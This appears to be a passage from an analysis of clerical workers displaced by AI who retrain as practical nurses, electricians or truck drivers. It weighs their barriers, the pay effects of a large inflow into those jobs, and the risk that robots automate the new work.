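Office workers who move into care or a trade often have to take up physical work at an age when it is getting harder. The Danish study of injured workers followed people who moved the other way, from manual trades to desk jobs. The WIOA records come closest to direct evidence. In them, customer service representatives often became truck drivers or movers, but this was before LLMs could have displaced many of them.

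Women make up 86% of the most vulnerable office workers, but nearly all electricians are men, so few of these women are likely to take up electrical work unless employers and unions change whom they recruit. Women who choose nursing instead lose nothing financially, because practical nurses earn slightly more than electricians and qualify in a quarter of the time. The division between men's and women's jobs may do more harm to displaced factory workers, if men who would make good nurses never consider nursing.

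Poor health is a harder obstacle to overcome. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists practical nurses among the occupations with the highest rates of injury and illness, because they lift patients and handle infectious material. Some also work nights, weekends and shifts of more than eight hours. A 50-year-old clerk with a bad back could pass every exam but still be unable to do the job.

Older job losers are also less likely to relocate, according to research by Brzozowski and Crossley that Manning and Aguirre cite. McKinsey estimates that about 76% of growing jobs cannot be done remotely, so moving might help them find work. Nearly every town needs some nurses and electricians, so a small-town clerk who retrains as either may be able to find work locally. A project manager is more likely to have to look in a large city.

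New technology can benefit newcomers to an occupation more than the people already in it. In Papanikolaou's summary of research with Kogan and others, technology that raised demand for an occupation also raised the earnings of people entering it. If AI tools make nurses or electricians more productive, a clerk who retrains for one of those jobs might benefit. But many of the newcomers in that research were probably young and may have learned the new tools at college.

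### If many clerks make the same move

An occupation that offers one displaced clerk a better job may not have room for large numbers of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that practical nursing will grow only as fast as the average occupation, adding 19,700 jobs between 2025 and 2035. It also projects about 51,800 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. Electricians have better prospects, with projected growth of 9%, or 75,900 jobs.

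If 5% of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers, or 305,000 people, became practical nurses over ten years, they would fill about 30,500 openings a year. That is nearly 60% of the total, so many people who would normally have become practical nurses would have to do something else. If the usual entrants all became practical nurses too, there would be about 44% more practical nurses in 2035 than the Bureau projects.

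The effect on pay would depend on how many more nurses hospitals and nursing homes hired as nurses' pay fell, which is measured by ε in the simplified formula from the discussion of easier entry. If ε is 2, median pay would fall from $64,400 to about $53,600, still well above customer service pay. If ε is 1, it would fall to about $44,600, eliminating the gain over customer service pay. Neither value is an estimate for nursing, and demand from an ageing population could be higher than the Bureau expects.

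An inflow that large is unlikely because every practical nursing course includes supervised clinical work, and colleges can admit only as many students as local hospitals and nursing homes are willing to supervise. This limit protects nurses' pay, but it would also make some clerks who are ready to train wait.

Jobs that people can learn in a few weeks have no similar barrier to entry. If clerical work shrank quickly, many displaced clerks would probably go first to nursing assistant jobs, child care and shops, where they could start earning almost at once. Manning and Aguirre give child care as an example of an occupation with little AI exposure that an influx of clerks could still change. The workers most likely to suffer from the added competition already earn little and never worked in an office.

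### Robots

Moving to physical work does not by itself protect workers from automation. McKinsey projects that automation could cut US working hours by an average of 21% by 2035, and Duwain Pinder, a partner at the firm, told Gioino that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work". Physical work makes up 39% of Latino workers' hours and 35% of Black workers', compared with 26% of White workers'. Latino workers hold 43% of hand-packing jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce.

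According to McKinsey, machines are most likely to take over tasks that are standardised, easy to check and harmless when they go wrong. Gioino contrasts answering a routine billing question with changing a patient's dose of medicine. By that test, machines are much more likely to replace people who pack boxes than nurses or electricians. Companies are trying out humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, where similar objects arrive in the same place all day. An electrician in an old house has to find hidden cables, and a mistake can start a fire. A nurse may have to lift a frightened patient who does not want to be moved.

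Truck driving's exposure to automation is harder to judge, because long stretches of motorway are fairly standardised but a mistake there can kill people. Ramírez and colleagues expect employment to fall in transportation and logistics, among other groups. Truck driving is the quickest route into better pay for many displaced workers, but those jobs may not last as long as some others.

How soon robots might arrive matters less for a short course than for a long one. At median pay, a customer service representative who starts the practical nursing course in January 2027 would recover the $10,000 she spent and her lost wages by the end of 2030. An electrical apprentice starting the same day would break even in 2032. The nursing course would lose her money only if robots became good enough, cheap enough and legally allowed to work in patients' rooms within about four years.

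AI could lower pay in the trades before robots do. Homeowners can already ask an LLM why a circuit keeps tripping and follow its instructions, which may let them do simple jobs without hiring an electrician. If such guidance let people with a few weeks' training do most electrical work safely, electricians' pay would probably fall. Most states require electricians to be licensed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These rules limit competition from less-trained workers, so electricians' pay depends partly on whether legislators leave them unchanged.
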